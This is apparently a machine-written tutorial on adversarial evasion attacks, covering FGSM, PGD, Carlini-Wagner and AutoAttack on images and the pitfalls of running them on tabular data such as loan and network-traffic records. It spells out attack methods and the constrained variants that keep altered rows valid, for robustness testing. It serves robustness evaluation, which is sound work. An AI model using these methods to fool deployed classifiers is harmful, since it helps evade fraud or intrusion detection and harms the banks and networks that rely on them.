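# Choosing adversarial attacks for tabular, text and speech models

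## How gradient attacks on images work and what they assume

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. Modern research on these examples began with photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a change too small to see could make a neural network misread an image. Other networks often misread the same altered image, including some trained on different pictures. Researchers later found similar weaknesses in language processing and speech recognition, as *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) notes, and in models that work on tables, such as a bank's records of loan applicants.

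The standard attacks still come from image research, and they rely on properties of pixels that a table row or a sentence may lack. We can identify these properties by looking at what the attacks compute.

### The attack as a search

An evasion attack alters the inputs of a model that has finished its training. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, set it apart from attacks that corrupt the training data. Write x for an image of d pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, y for its correct label, and δ for the change. The attacker looks for a δ that meets three conditions:

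model(x + δ) ≠ y,  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,  0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs one particular wrong label.

The bars around δ stand for a distance, and the choice of distance determines which changes fit the budget. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so a budget in L∞ lets every pixel move by up to ε. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a big change to one pixel leaves less budget for the others. L0, which appears less often, counts the altered pixels. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual budgets for two standard image collections. For CIFAR-10, which holds small colour pictures in ten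 classes, they are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, they are 4/255 and 3.0. The L∞ and L2 budgets set different limits. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

Whether the model errs is a yes-or-no condition, which doesn't show how to change the input to cause an error. Attackers therefore use the loss L(x, y), the quantity that training reduces. For a classifier, this is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so raising the loss lowers p.

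### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treated the loss as if it were a straight line near x. Let g be its gradient with respect to the input: one number per pixel, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. To first order,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Under an L∞ budget each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do. The sum is therefore largest when each term is largest on its own, which means δᵢ = ε where gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. That is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

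x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. With an L2 budget, the same reasoning gives a step along g itself, scaled to length ε, so the pixels with the largest absolute gradients change most.

Suppose a model gives a three-pixel image the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃, assigns class A the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and predicts A when s is positive. The image (0.5, 0.4, 0.7) belongs to class A. Its score is 0.5, so p = 0.622 and the loss is 0.474. The gradient of the loss is (p − 1) times the weights, or (−0.755, 1.133, −0.378), with signs (−, +, −). At ε = 0.1, FGSM therefore darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the second, giving (0.4, 0.5, 0.6). The score falls to −0.1 and p to 0.475, so the model predicts B. The linear approximation puts the new loss at 0.701, and the true loss is 0.744. Brightening all three pixels by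 0.1, a change of the same size in both L∞ and L2, would have left the score at 0.5.

The attack therefore depends on the direction of the step, and with more pixels a smaller step is enough. Goodfellow and colleagues note that if the weights have average magnitude m, a signed step moves the score of a linear model by ε·m·n over n pixels. Here that is 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6. With 3,072 values and the same average weight, an ε of about 0.0001 would move the score as far. They argued that adversarial examples exist mainly because networks behave nearly linearly and have very many inputs.

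For logistic regression, the type of model in the example, FGSM finds the most harmful change within the L∞ budget. On a logistic model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. For a deep network, FGSM only approximates the most harmful change, but at the same ε it still made one such network misclassify 89.4% of altered images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

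### Many steps: projected gradient descent

A curved loss soon departs from its straight-line approximation, and the obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and compute the gradient afresh after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the reference attack under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). They fix a set S of allowed changes, state the attacker's problem as maximising L(x + δ, y) over all δ in S, and repeat the update

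xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns any point that has left the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget the projection amounts to clipping. Take the three-pixel image again with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.06. After one step the image is (0.44, 0.46, 0.64). The next step would give (0.38, 0.52, 0.58), which is 0.12 away from the original in each pixel, and clipping brings it back to (0.4, 0.5, 0.6). On a linear model PGD ends where FGSM did. On a curved one it can end somewhere worse for the model, and attackers usually begin from a random point inside the region and restart several times in case one run gets stuck.

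Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that PGD does about as well as any attack that uses only first derivatives. The conjecture is about the search itself, so it does not cover badly chosen settings or a loss with no usable gradient, both of which have since caused problems.

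In a recent small-scale comparison, Hummel and colleagues trained a compact network on MNIST and attacked it with both methods, using 20 steps of size 0.01 for PGD.

| Budget ε (L∞) | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.63% | 98.63% | none |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 1.13 |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 9.48 |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 27.73 |
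| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 1.31 |

The two methods hardly differ at small budgets, where a linear approximation is accurate, but they differ more in the middle of the range. Twenty steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.20, so this PGD attack could not use the full budget at ε = 0.30, and the true worst case may be even lower.

### The smallest change: Carlini and Wagner

FGSM and PGD spend a fixed budget. A minimum-norm attack turns the problem around and looks for the smallest change that produces an error, a division that Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, use to sort the whole field. The best-known method of this kind comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their objective is

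minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

The function f is zero or negative exactly when the model gives the target label t. The best version of f is the highest score among the other labels minus the score of t, with negative values set to zero. These scores are logits, the raw values the network computes before turning them into probabilities. The constant c balances keeping the change small against getting the label t, and a binary search finds the smallest c that still works. To keep pixels in range without clipping, Carlini and Wagner write each altered pixel as ½(tanh w + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimise over w.

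"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) introduced new attacks to test defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks succeeded on every image, which showed that distillation had stopped the older attacks but left the network about as vulnerable as before.

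### What the attacker can see, and two meanings of "transfer"

All three methods need the gradient, so they assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's parameters. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Score-based attacks use the score of each class, while decision-based attacks use only the final label.

A black-box attacker can still use gradients indirectly by training a surrogate model, attacking it with full access, and submitting the resulting examples to the real target. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes this method as fooling the original network with high probability, though that probability depends heavily on the target. Mądry and colleagues trained two networks to resist PGD. Under direct white-box attack, the networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10.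 Against examples made on other models, they kept more than 95% on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10. Testing with only the indirect attack would have overstated the robustness of both networks.

Adversarial examples computed on another network sometimes work better than examples computed on the target network itself, which is a warning sign that the direct attack is weak. After Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples, new FGSM examples computed on that network raised its error to 17.9%, while examples computed on the old, undefended network raised it to 19.6%. An attacker with full knowledge of a network should do at least as well as one without it, so FGSM run directly was probably missing adversarial examples.

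The relevant property here is transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made against one model to fool another. "Transfer" can also mean reusing an attack method on another kind of data. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) does this by applying FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack to tables with the formulas unchanged. Neither kind of transfer is evidence of the other. PGD may run on a table of loan applications but produce rows that fool no second model. Likewise, adversarial images that fool many networks don't show whether PGD makes sense for loan applications.

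### Robust accuracy and the move to ensembles

The usual measure of a model under attack is robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly whatever change the attacker makes within the budget. In practice nobody can try every change, so testers report the share still classified correctly after a particular attack. That figure can overestimate robust accuracy but not underestimate it, because the attack may miss changes that would cause an error.

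Testers calculate attack success rate with different denominators, so it doesn't always equal 100% minus robust accuracy. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 images right and an attack flips 45 of those. Robust accuracy is 45%. Cinà and colleagues' formula divides all the wrong answers, including the 10 from before the attack, by all 100 images, which gives a success rate of 55%. A tester who attacks only the 90 images that the model got right would report 50%.

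PGD had become the default test by 2020, but *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that it often overestimated robustness. Two causes were the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient disappears when the model is very confident. For example, multiplying the three-pixel model's weights by 100 doesn't change its decision on any possible image, but it raises the original image's score to 50. The computer then rounds p to exactly 1, so the gradient, (p − 1) times the weights, is exactly zero. FGSM therefore leaves the image unchanged and the model looks perfectly robust, although (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) still fools it.

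AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss built from a ratio of differences between logits, which does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack. The fourth, Square Attack, is a score-based search that proposes random changes and uses no gradient. On 49 published models with defences, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. The four attacks can give very different results on the same model. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the version with the other loss. Another stayed at 79.28% under FAB but fell to 20.44%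 under Square Attack.

AutoAttack is still widely used, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. AutoAttack also supplies the rankings of RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust image models. Scionis and colleagues object that those rankings rest on a single ε. When they varied ε for L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by five places or more. They propose plotting robust accuracy against ε, and they compute the curve with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, for which the tester can set the amount of computation. At their largest setting, the ensembles came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best result of the full attack pool on 12 of 13 unseen models in L2 and on 10 of 13 in L∞. The gains over AutoAttack, which was already good, are mostly small. Faulty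 code makes a much bigger difference. Cinà and colleagues found that the self-adjusting PGD scored 90.9% on their measure of attack quality when they took it from one software library and 26% from another.

### Four assumptions

Better ensembles refine a method that takes several things for granted, and images mostly grant them.

The model's derivative must be useful to the attack as well as exist. The rescaled three-pixel model has a derivative everywhere, but the computer returns zero for it. Where this assumption fails, the attack finds few or no adversarial examples, and the tester overestimates the model's robustness.

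Gradient attacks also assume that any small change to a legitimate input gives another legitimate input. For pixels this is nearly true. Stored images hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, so most of the values that PGD passes through are not valid pixel values. Carlini and Wagner optimize over continuous values and then round the result. When rounding spoils an attack, they repair it by changing one pixel at a time, and this repair never failed. Rounding works because the nearest valid value is at most half a unit away. An input that falls between two words, or between "married" and "single", has no comparably close valid value to round to. A tester who counts such inputs as successful attacks makes the model look weaker than it is.

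These attacks also assume that each pixel can change independently. FGSM picks a sign for each pixel without regard to its neighbours, and PGD clips each pixel separately. Both steps rely on the allowed region being a box, with one interval per coordinate and no rule that links them. This suits images, where one pixel can darken while the next brightens, but a table may contain a total that has to equal the sum of its parts.

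Finally, the attacks assume that a person can't see a change with a small norm. Mądry and colleagues chose the L∞ ball as a stand-in for visual similarity but said that better notions of similarity were needed, and Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance matches human perception perfectly. Even for images, a small norm often serves to preserve the correct answer rather than to hide the change. A change of 0.25 per pixel is plain to see on an MNIST digit, but Goodfellow and colleagues defend it because people can still read the digit. In a table, a small norm is an even less reliable sign that a change will go unnoticed because, as He and colleagues observe, anyone who reads the row can easily spot a changed value.

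## What goes wrong when an image attack is run on a table

### One loan record

A bank might use a neural network to predict whether a loan applicant will default. The application form asks whether the applicant rents, owns or has a mortgage. Networks take numbers as input, so the bank uses one-hot encoding, which represents each category as a row of zeros with a single 1. Rent becomes (1, 0, 0), own becomes (0, 1, 0) and mortgage becomes (0, 0, 1).

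Suppose the network classifies a renter correctly and the gradient of the loss on the three entries is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.9). With ε = 0.3, FGSM lowers the first entry by 0.3 and raises the other two by 0.3, which gives (0.7, 0.3, 0.3), an answer no applicant can give. The network will still process it, because its first layer only multiplies and adds numbers. If the prediction changes, a tester who looks only at predictions will record a success.

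Rounding, which repairs altered pixels, doesn't help here. The nearest valid category is the one with the largest entry, so (0.7, 0.3, 0.3) goes back to (1, 0, 0), which undoes the attack's change. A real switch from "rent" to "mortgage" changes two entries by 1 each, a distance of 1 in L∞ and √2 (about 1.41) in L2. An L∞ budget below 1 therefore rules out every change of category. A budget of 1 permits them, but if the bank has scaled its numerical columns to run from 0 to 1, it also allows any value in that range for income and debt, so no single ε suits both kinds of column.

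With a larger step of ε = 0.6, FGSM gives (0.4, 0.6, 0.6), a tie between "own" and "mortgage", because it uses only the signs of the gradient. If we also use the sizes, then to first order, switching from "rent" to "mortgage" raises the loss by 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, while switching to "own" raises it by 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. So the gradient contains useful information about categories, although a linear approximation is less reliable over a full unit than over a small step.

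The attack also distorts the rest of the row. If the bank scales age so that 18 becomes 0 and 78 becomes 1, and the gradient on age is negative, the same step of 0.3 changes an applicant's age from 40 to 22. The row also lists card debt of $4,000, other debt of $6,000 and total debt of $10,000, which the bank divides by 20,000 to get 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With gradient signs (+, −, +), FGSM produces 0.5, 0 and 0.8. The applicant now has $10,000 of card debt and no other debt, but a total of $16,000. No combination of positive and negative signs would keep the total correct, because the sum of the two parts changes by 0.6, 0 or −0.6, while the listed total changes by 0.3 or −0.3.

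### The rules a row has to obey

A constraint is a rule that every real input satisfies, and a valid example is an altered input that satisfies all the stated constraints. Some constraints apply to a single column. For example, a loan term is a whole number of months, and an age has a lower and an upper limit. PGD's clipping can enforce the limits. One-hot encoding ties several columns together, since exactly one of them must be 1. Some features are fixed, meaning the attacker cannot change them. Relations such as the debt total link separate features. *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, which introduces the gradient attack CAPGD for tables, attributes the lack of effective robustness tests for deep models on tables to categories, fixed features and relations between features.

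The fixed features depend on the attacker as well as the data. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, point out that someone who builds a phishing page controls most of the features that a phishing detector uses, such as the length of the web address. An attacker has less freedom with network traffic, because the number of packets limits how many bytes they can carry. An attack that changes the two counts separately can result in a record of traffic that no network could produce.

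Even an illustration meant to look realistic can break these rules. In an example from He and colleagues, changing three numbers in a record from the German Credit dataset flips the prediction from "no default" to "default". The loan's duration goes from 24 to 31.3 months, its amount from 2,384 to 4,606 marks, and the applicant's age from 64 to 58.6. An applicant can't become five years younger. The amount raises a different problem, since a loan nearly twice as large may be riskier. If "default" is now the correct answer, the new prediction isn't an error and the record isn't an adversarial example.

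### How far impossible records can inflate a result

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measured the effect of such records with AURORA, a tool that attacks models for tables and discounts implausible results. Their test model, a CatBoost tree ensemble, sorted network connections into normal traffic and several kinds of intrusion with 99.74% accuracy. Its only inputs were two numbers (bytes sent and the longest gap between packets) and two categories (the protocol and the state of the connection).

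HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack designed for images, changed 81.8% of the predictions on 1,000 connections. The altered records were impossible, with values as high as 247,739 in connection-state columns that should hold only 0 or 1. Silva and colleagues then ran a constrained version that repairs each record after the attack. It rounds whole-number features and, within each category, sets the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0. This version changed 42.9% of the predictions, so nearly half of the attack's apparent effect disappeared. The drop was similar when the attack tried to pass 737 intrusions off as normal traffic. It succeeded every time without the repair and 48.3% of the time with it.

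The 42.9% figure understates how many predictions valid records can change, because repairing a record after the attack can undo a success that a different valid record would have kept. A2PM, a search attack made for tables, changed 89.2% of the same predictions, more than HopSkipJump did even with impossible values.

AURORA also reports a third figure for the unrepaired attack, 0.12%, which needs some unpacking. The tool measures how far a record has moved by combining the Euclidean distance over scaled numerical features with the number of one-hot entries that differ. It compares this distance D with a threshold

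T = 2C + the sum of the absolute medians of the numerical features

where C is the number of categorical features. The factor 2 is there because a change of category alters two entries. Up to T, a result counts in full. Beyond it, with x = D − T, AURORA multiplies the result by a weight:

weight = 1 − 0.9x/T for x up to T, and T / (20x − 10T) for larger x

For each invalid category in a record beyond the threshold, AURORA also adds a tenth of T per categorical feature to the distance. Here T was 4.03 and the unrepaired HopSkipJump records had a median distance of 147.22, so x = 147.22 − 4.03 = 143.19 and the weight was about 0.0014. Multiplying the original rate of 81.8% by this weight gives 0.12%. Because the weight comes from a median and is applied to the whole rate, the result does not mean that about one altered record in a thousand was valid.

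The threshold of 4.03 is an ad hoc choice. Nearly all of it comes from the term 2C, so a record can swap both its protocol and its connection state, half of the model's inputs, and still keep its full weight. The repaired HopSkipJump records had a median distance of 4.0, the distance produced by swapping two categories. Some invalid records also keep their full weight because, as Silva and colleagues describe it, the penalty for invalid categories applies only once a record has passed the threshold. An entry like (0.7, 0.3, 0.3) differs from (1, 0, 0) in three places, so if that were the only change, the record would stay below the threshold.

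Discounting impossible records can also produce the opposite error. AURORA combines its measures into a robustness score from 0 to 100. Under the repaired attacks and A2PM, the CatBoost model scored 65 on average and 13 in the worst case. Under the unrepaired attacks it scored 83 and 73, because AURORA discounted most of their successes and had no valid ones to count instead. Silva and colleagues warn that these higher scores can lead a tester to mistake a weak model for a robust one.

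These results come from one model and one small dataset with four features. The repair covers categories and whole numbers but not relations between features, which Silva and colleagues leave to future work, so even the 42.9% may include connections that could not occur.

### An attack that stops short of its budget

Badly chosen settings can make a model look strong even without a penalty. Rajhans and Khawarev trained a small neural network on UNSW-NB15, a collection of network traffic records, after scaling every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They attacked it with L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.30 and called its average accuracy over that range the robustness index, so a stronger attack gives a lower index. PGD, run with ten steps of 0.01, came out weaker than FGSM, which is unexpected because PGD is a refinement of FGSM.

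PGD's small step size explains most of why it does worse than FGSM. Ten steps of 0.01 move a feature by at most 0.10, a third of the 0.30 budget that FGSM uses in one step. If that is the cause, PGD should overtake FGSM once its steps can cover the whole budget, and longer steps should then make little further difference. Rajhans and Khawarev ran PGD with five step sizes, always for ten steps, and their results fit both predictions.

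| Attack | Furthest a feature can move at ε = 0.30 | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, step 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, step 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, step 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.679 |
| PGD, step 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.674 |
| FGSM | 0.30 | 0.713 |

Rajhans and Khawarev explain the result differently. They argue that clipping keeps PGD away from the edge of the allowed region at small budgets. They also say that at the largest budget ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.30, but the correct total is 0.10. Clipping is also unlikely to be the cause, because it moves an overshooting point onto the edge, and the longest steps, which overshoot most, produced the strongest attacks.

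They also call the effect specific to tables with this kind of scaling, but the MNIST comparison by Hummel and colleagues had the same shortfall at its largest budget. The danger for tables is that reused attack code may keep a setting chosen for images. Ten steps of 0.01 are ample for the usual CIFAR-10 budget of about 0.03. Rajhans and Khawarev recommend a step of ε divided by the number of steps, which is better but leaves no room for a step in the wrong direction. If the gradient on one feature points the wrong way for one step out of ten, that feature ends at 0.8ε.

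An attack's steps can also be too long. In experiments by He and colleagues, the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random starting point, was run against FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. On several datasets its success rate fell as the budget grew, on one of them from 100% to about 40%. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the attack itself must have caused the fall. They traced it to steps of 0.2, a fifth of each feature's range, which jumped over the regions where the model errs. Using twenty steps of 0.05 removed the drop. Because they changed both the number and the size of the steps, the experiment doesn't fully separate their effects.

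None of the attacks in Rajhans and Khawarev's study enforces constraints, so the default PGD result includes impossible traffic records, which make the network look weaker than it is. The attack's short steps make the network look stronger than it is. The index of 0.761 could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of how well the network would withstand real attackers.

### Measuring whether a changed row is plausible

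A tester who has fixed the step size still needs to know which changes are small. He et al. judge an altered row by four measures.

Proximity is the average L2 distance between the original rows and the altered ones. A tester who prefers small distances will choose the wrong record for the loan applicant, because the impossible (0.7, 0.3, 0.3) is only 0.52 from "rent", while a real change to "mortgage" is 1.41 away.

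Sparsity is the share of columns that differ. Despite the name, a high value means the attack changed many columns. Sparsity doesn't measure the size of the changes, so it also depends on whether the software counts a difference in the eighth decimal place.

Sensitivity divides the change in each numerical feature by that feature's standard deviation, then adds up the results. A $5,000 change therefore counts for more in a column where most applicants are within $2,000 of each other than in one where they differ by $50,000.

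Deviation is the share of altered rows that are statistical outliers. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how features vary together. Its square is

MD² = (x′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − μ)

where x′ is the altered row, μ the mean of the data and Σ the covariance matrix, which records the spread of each feature and how each pair moves together. A row counts as an outlier if MD² exceeds a cut-off from the chi-squared distribution. Suppose income and loan size have a correlation of 0.9. An applicant one standard deviation above the mean on both has MD² = 2/1.9, or about 1.05. An applicant one standard deviation above on income and one below on loan size has MD² = 2/0.1 = 20. The usual 5% cut-off for two features is 5.99, so only the second applicant is an outlier, though both are equally far from the mean in L2.

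Mahalanobis distance comes closer to what a suspicious bank clerk might notice, but it does not test constraints. When one column always equals the sum of two others, or a set of one-hot columns always adds up to 1, the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse. The common workaround, the pseudo-inverse, gives zero weight to the directions in which a row breaks the rule, so a total that is wrong by $6,000 could pass unnoticed.

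He and colleagues also combine the four measures into one score from 0 to 1 by rescaling them and taking their harmonic mean. A lower score means the attack is harder to notice. A harmonic mean is pulled toward its smallest term, so one low measure can keep the score low even when the others are high. When PGD was run against logistic regression on COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, every altered row was an outlier and the attack had changed 56% of the columns. The score was still only 0.30, because rescaled sensitivity was 0.11. Looking at the four measures separately is safer.

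### Image attacks on eleven datasets

He and colleagues used these measures to compare FGSM, BIM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool. DeepFool treats the boundary between two predictions as locally flat, moves the input to the nearest point on it, and repeats until the prediction changes. They tested the attacks, along with random Gaussian noise, on logistic regression and three neural networks, using eleven datasets. Eight of the datasets contain only numbers, and three mix numbers with categories.

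On the numerical datasets, the attacks mostly work as they do on images. Against logistic regression on Higgs, a physics dataset with 28 features, FGSM and DeepFool both reached 100% success. FGSM moved the rows by an average L2 distance of 1.29 and all the resulting rows were outliers, while DeepFool moved them by 0.014 and 12% were outliers. Part of this gap arises because He and colleagues compared all datasets at ε = 0.3, although they had found that 0.07 was enough for Higgs. At 0.07, a row with 28 features can move by at most 0.37. DeepFool doesn't use ε, which is an advantage when each dataset would need its own value. But on BreastCancer, where the records cluster tightly, at least two-thirds of the rows that DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner produced were outliers.

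Results on datasets that mix numerical and categorical features are harder to interpret. Adult, a census dataset, has six numerical features and eight categorical ones, and the categorical features take up 99 of its 105 columns. These are the results for logistic regression and a plain neural network, with ε = 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD.

| Attack | Logistic regression: success | Columns changed | L2 distance | Neural network: success | Columns changed | L2 distance |
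|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.97% | 42.9% | 1.96 | 29.9% | 5.0% | 0.63 |
| BIM | 99.97% | 42.9% | 1.96 | 29.9% | 5.0% | 0.63 |
| PGD | 99.97% | 42.9% | 1.95 | 29.1% | 51.8% | 1.33 |
| DeepFool | 83.3% | 32.7% | 0.41 | 41.4% | 3.4% | 0.36 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 20.0% | 99.8% | 0.05 | 24.1% | 99.8% | 0.00 |
| Gaussian noise | 19.6% | 52.2% | 0.72 | 21.7% | 52.3% | 0.72 |

The reported success rates appear to include rows that the model got wrong before the attack. Both models had an ordinary error rate of about 17%, so a success rate of 20% is only weak evidence that an attack worked. The clearest example is jm1, a software dataset, where the Carlini-Wagner attack moved the rows by 0.0000 on average and its 19.25% success rate against logistic regression was exactly the model's error rate on unaltered data.

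FGSM's success rate was 29.9% against the neural network and 99.97% against logistic regression, but neither figure shows that the neural network is more robust. Against logistic regression, FGSM changed about 45 columns per row, so it must have changed many one-hot columns. At ε = 0.3 no category can switch completely, so those columns held fractions like the 0.7 and 0.3 in the loan example, and the near-perfect success rate depends on rows that cannot describe real people. The reported L2 distance of 1.96 is consistent with changes of this size, since 45 changes of 0.3 give a distance of 2.01.

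Against the neural network, FGSM changed about five columns, roughly the number of numerical features. He and colleagues suggest that attacks avoid changing categories because each switch changes two columns. That may hold for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which try to keep the total change small. But FGSM's L∞ budget limits each column separately, so changing more columns doesn't use up more of the budget. FGSM leaves a column alone only if the gradient there is zero or clipping cancels the step. Clipping would probably cancel about half the steps, so the result suggests that the network's code passed no gradient back to the categorical columns. If so, FGSM was attacking only 6 of the 105 columns, and the 29.9% is weak evidence of how the network would respond to a change of job or marital status.

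PGD seems to be the exception, because it changed about half of the categorical columns in every neural network. These changes are probably noise left over from its random start. He and colleagues credit its projection step, but BIM uses the same projection and left those columns almost untouched. By their definitions, the two methods differ only in PGD's random start. Random noise pushes about half of the zeros below 0, where clipping restores them, and the other half above 0, where they stay if no gradient moves them. Gaussian noise changed 52.3% of the columns in this network and PGD changed 51.8%. If noise between 0 and 0.3 remained on half of the 99 columns, BIM's distance of 0.63 would grow to about 1.37, close to PGD's 1.33. The changes did not raise PGD's success rate.

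The Carlini-Wagner figures show why measuring sparsity requires a tolerance. In the full results, the attack changes 99.8% of Adult's columns by a total distance of about zero, but the discussion of the mixed datasets puts its overall sparsity at 0 to 2%. Rounding errors would explain the difference if one count included them and the other ignored them.

He et al. rank DeepFool first because it succeeds with small, plausible changes, and describe FGSM, BIM and PGD as effective but easy to notice. The ranking is reasonable for the numerical datasets. For categorical features, they suggest replacing L2 with a measure such as Gower's distance, which averages over features instead of columns. A numerical feature contributes its change as a fraction of its range, and a categorical feature contributes 0 if it is unchanged and 1 if it changes. A change from "rent" to "mortgage" then counts once,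 however many columns the encoding uses. Gower's distance cannot generate valid records, so it must be paired with an attack that can.

### Changing a compressed version of the record

An on-manifold attack, proposed for tables in 2025, tries to keep the altered rows plausible. Because features depend on each other, real records fill only a small part of the space of possible rows. Researchers call this part the data manifold. The attacker first trains a network on ordinary records to compress each row into a short list of numbers and rebuild the row from it. The attack then changes the list, rebuilds a full row, and checks whether the target model gets the new row wrong.

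In the loan example, such a network could store two of the three debts and rebuild the total from them, since the total was correct in every row it was trained on. Changing the stored numbers would then change the debts together. If the network rebuilds housing by taking the most likely of the three categories, every altered row also has a valid housing category.

However, the network learns constraints only approximately, and some may have to hold to the dollar. A rebuilt total might be $9,870 when the parts add up to $10,000. The network also rebuilds fixed features such as age, so the attacker has to restore them afterwards and test the prediction again. Compression loses detail too, so a row may change slightly even when the attack has left its compressed list alone. A tester should check the prediction on that unattacked copy first, or some apparent successes will be compression errors.

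Rajhans and Khawarev recommend moving altered traffic records back onto the manifold of valid records, but a record can be valid without being typical. For example, a 75-year-old applicant with a high income and no debts may be rare in a bank's files, and a network trained on those files may never produce one. An attacker can still submit such an application, and an attack confined to typical records would miss it.

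## Gradient attacks that respect the rules of a table

A tester can write down a table's rules and build them into the attack instead of leaving a network to learn them approximately. A gradient attack can use a rule only if the rule has a gradient, so the tester must first turn each yes-or-no rule into a number that shrinks as a row comes closer to satisfying it.

### Turning a rule into a penalty

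In *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, Simonetto (2024) worked with a Luxembourg bank and identified two sources of the rules its data must follow. Some rules describe the real object, such as the rule that a transaction has a positive amount. Others arise when engineers compute features from a client's history. For example, the client's smallest transaction can't exceed the average one.

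*Constrained Adaptive Attack* expresses such rules as comparisons between numbers, features and simple arithmetic, joined by "and" or "or". A rule can also refer to a feature's original value, which lets a tester specify that an attacker may add network connections but not remove them. Each kind of rule has its own penalty:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a = b | absolute value of a − b |
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
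| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), with τ tiny |
| A and B | penalty of A + penalty of B |
| A or B | the smaller of the two penalties |

The penalty is zero when the row satisfies the rule. In loan data from the American lender Lending Club, a loan runs for 36 or 60 months, and an applicant's open accounts can't outnumber all the accounts on record. Together, the two rules give

penalty = min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open − total)

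A row with a term of 40 months, 12 open accounts and 10 accounts in total has a penalty of min(4, 20) + 2 = 6. The slopes of the penalty show that the row can be repaired by shortening the term and either lowering the number of open accounts or raising the total.

### Two aims in one loss

Constrained PGD, or CPGD, subtracts these penalties from the loss that PGD maximises:

L(x) = classification loss − sum of the penalties

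The first term of L rewards changes that make the model err, and the second penalizes changes that break rules. Suppose each extra open account raises the classification loss by 0.3. Up to the limit of 10 accounts, the penalty is zero, so the attack adds accounts. Beyond 10, each account still raises the classification loss by 0.3 but also raises the penalty by 1, so L falls by 0.7 and the attack removes the excess accounts.

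If the classification loss rose by 1.5 per account instead, L would keep rising by 0.5 per account beyond the limit, and the attack would move further into impossible rows. The formula weights all penalties equally, so the balance also depends on the columns' units. Unless the tester rescales the columns, a debt total that is wrong by $100 adds a larger penalty than a loan term that is wrong by 12 months.

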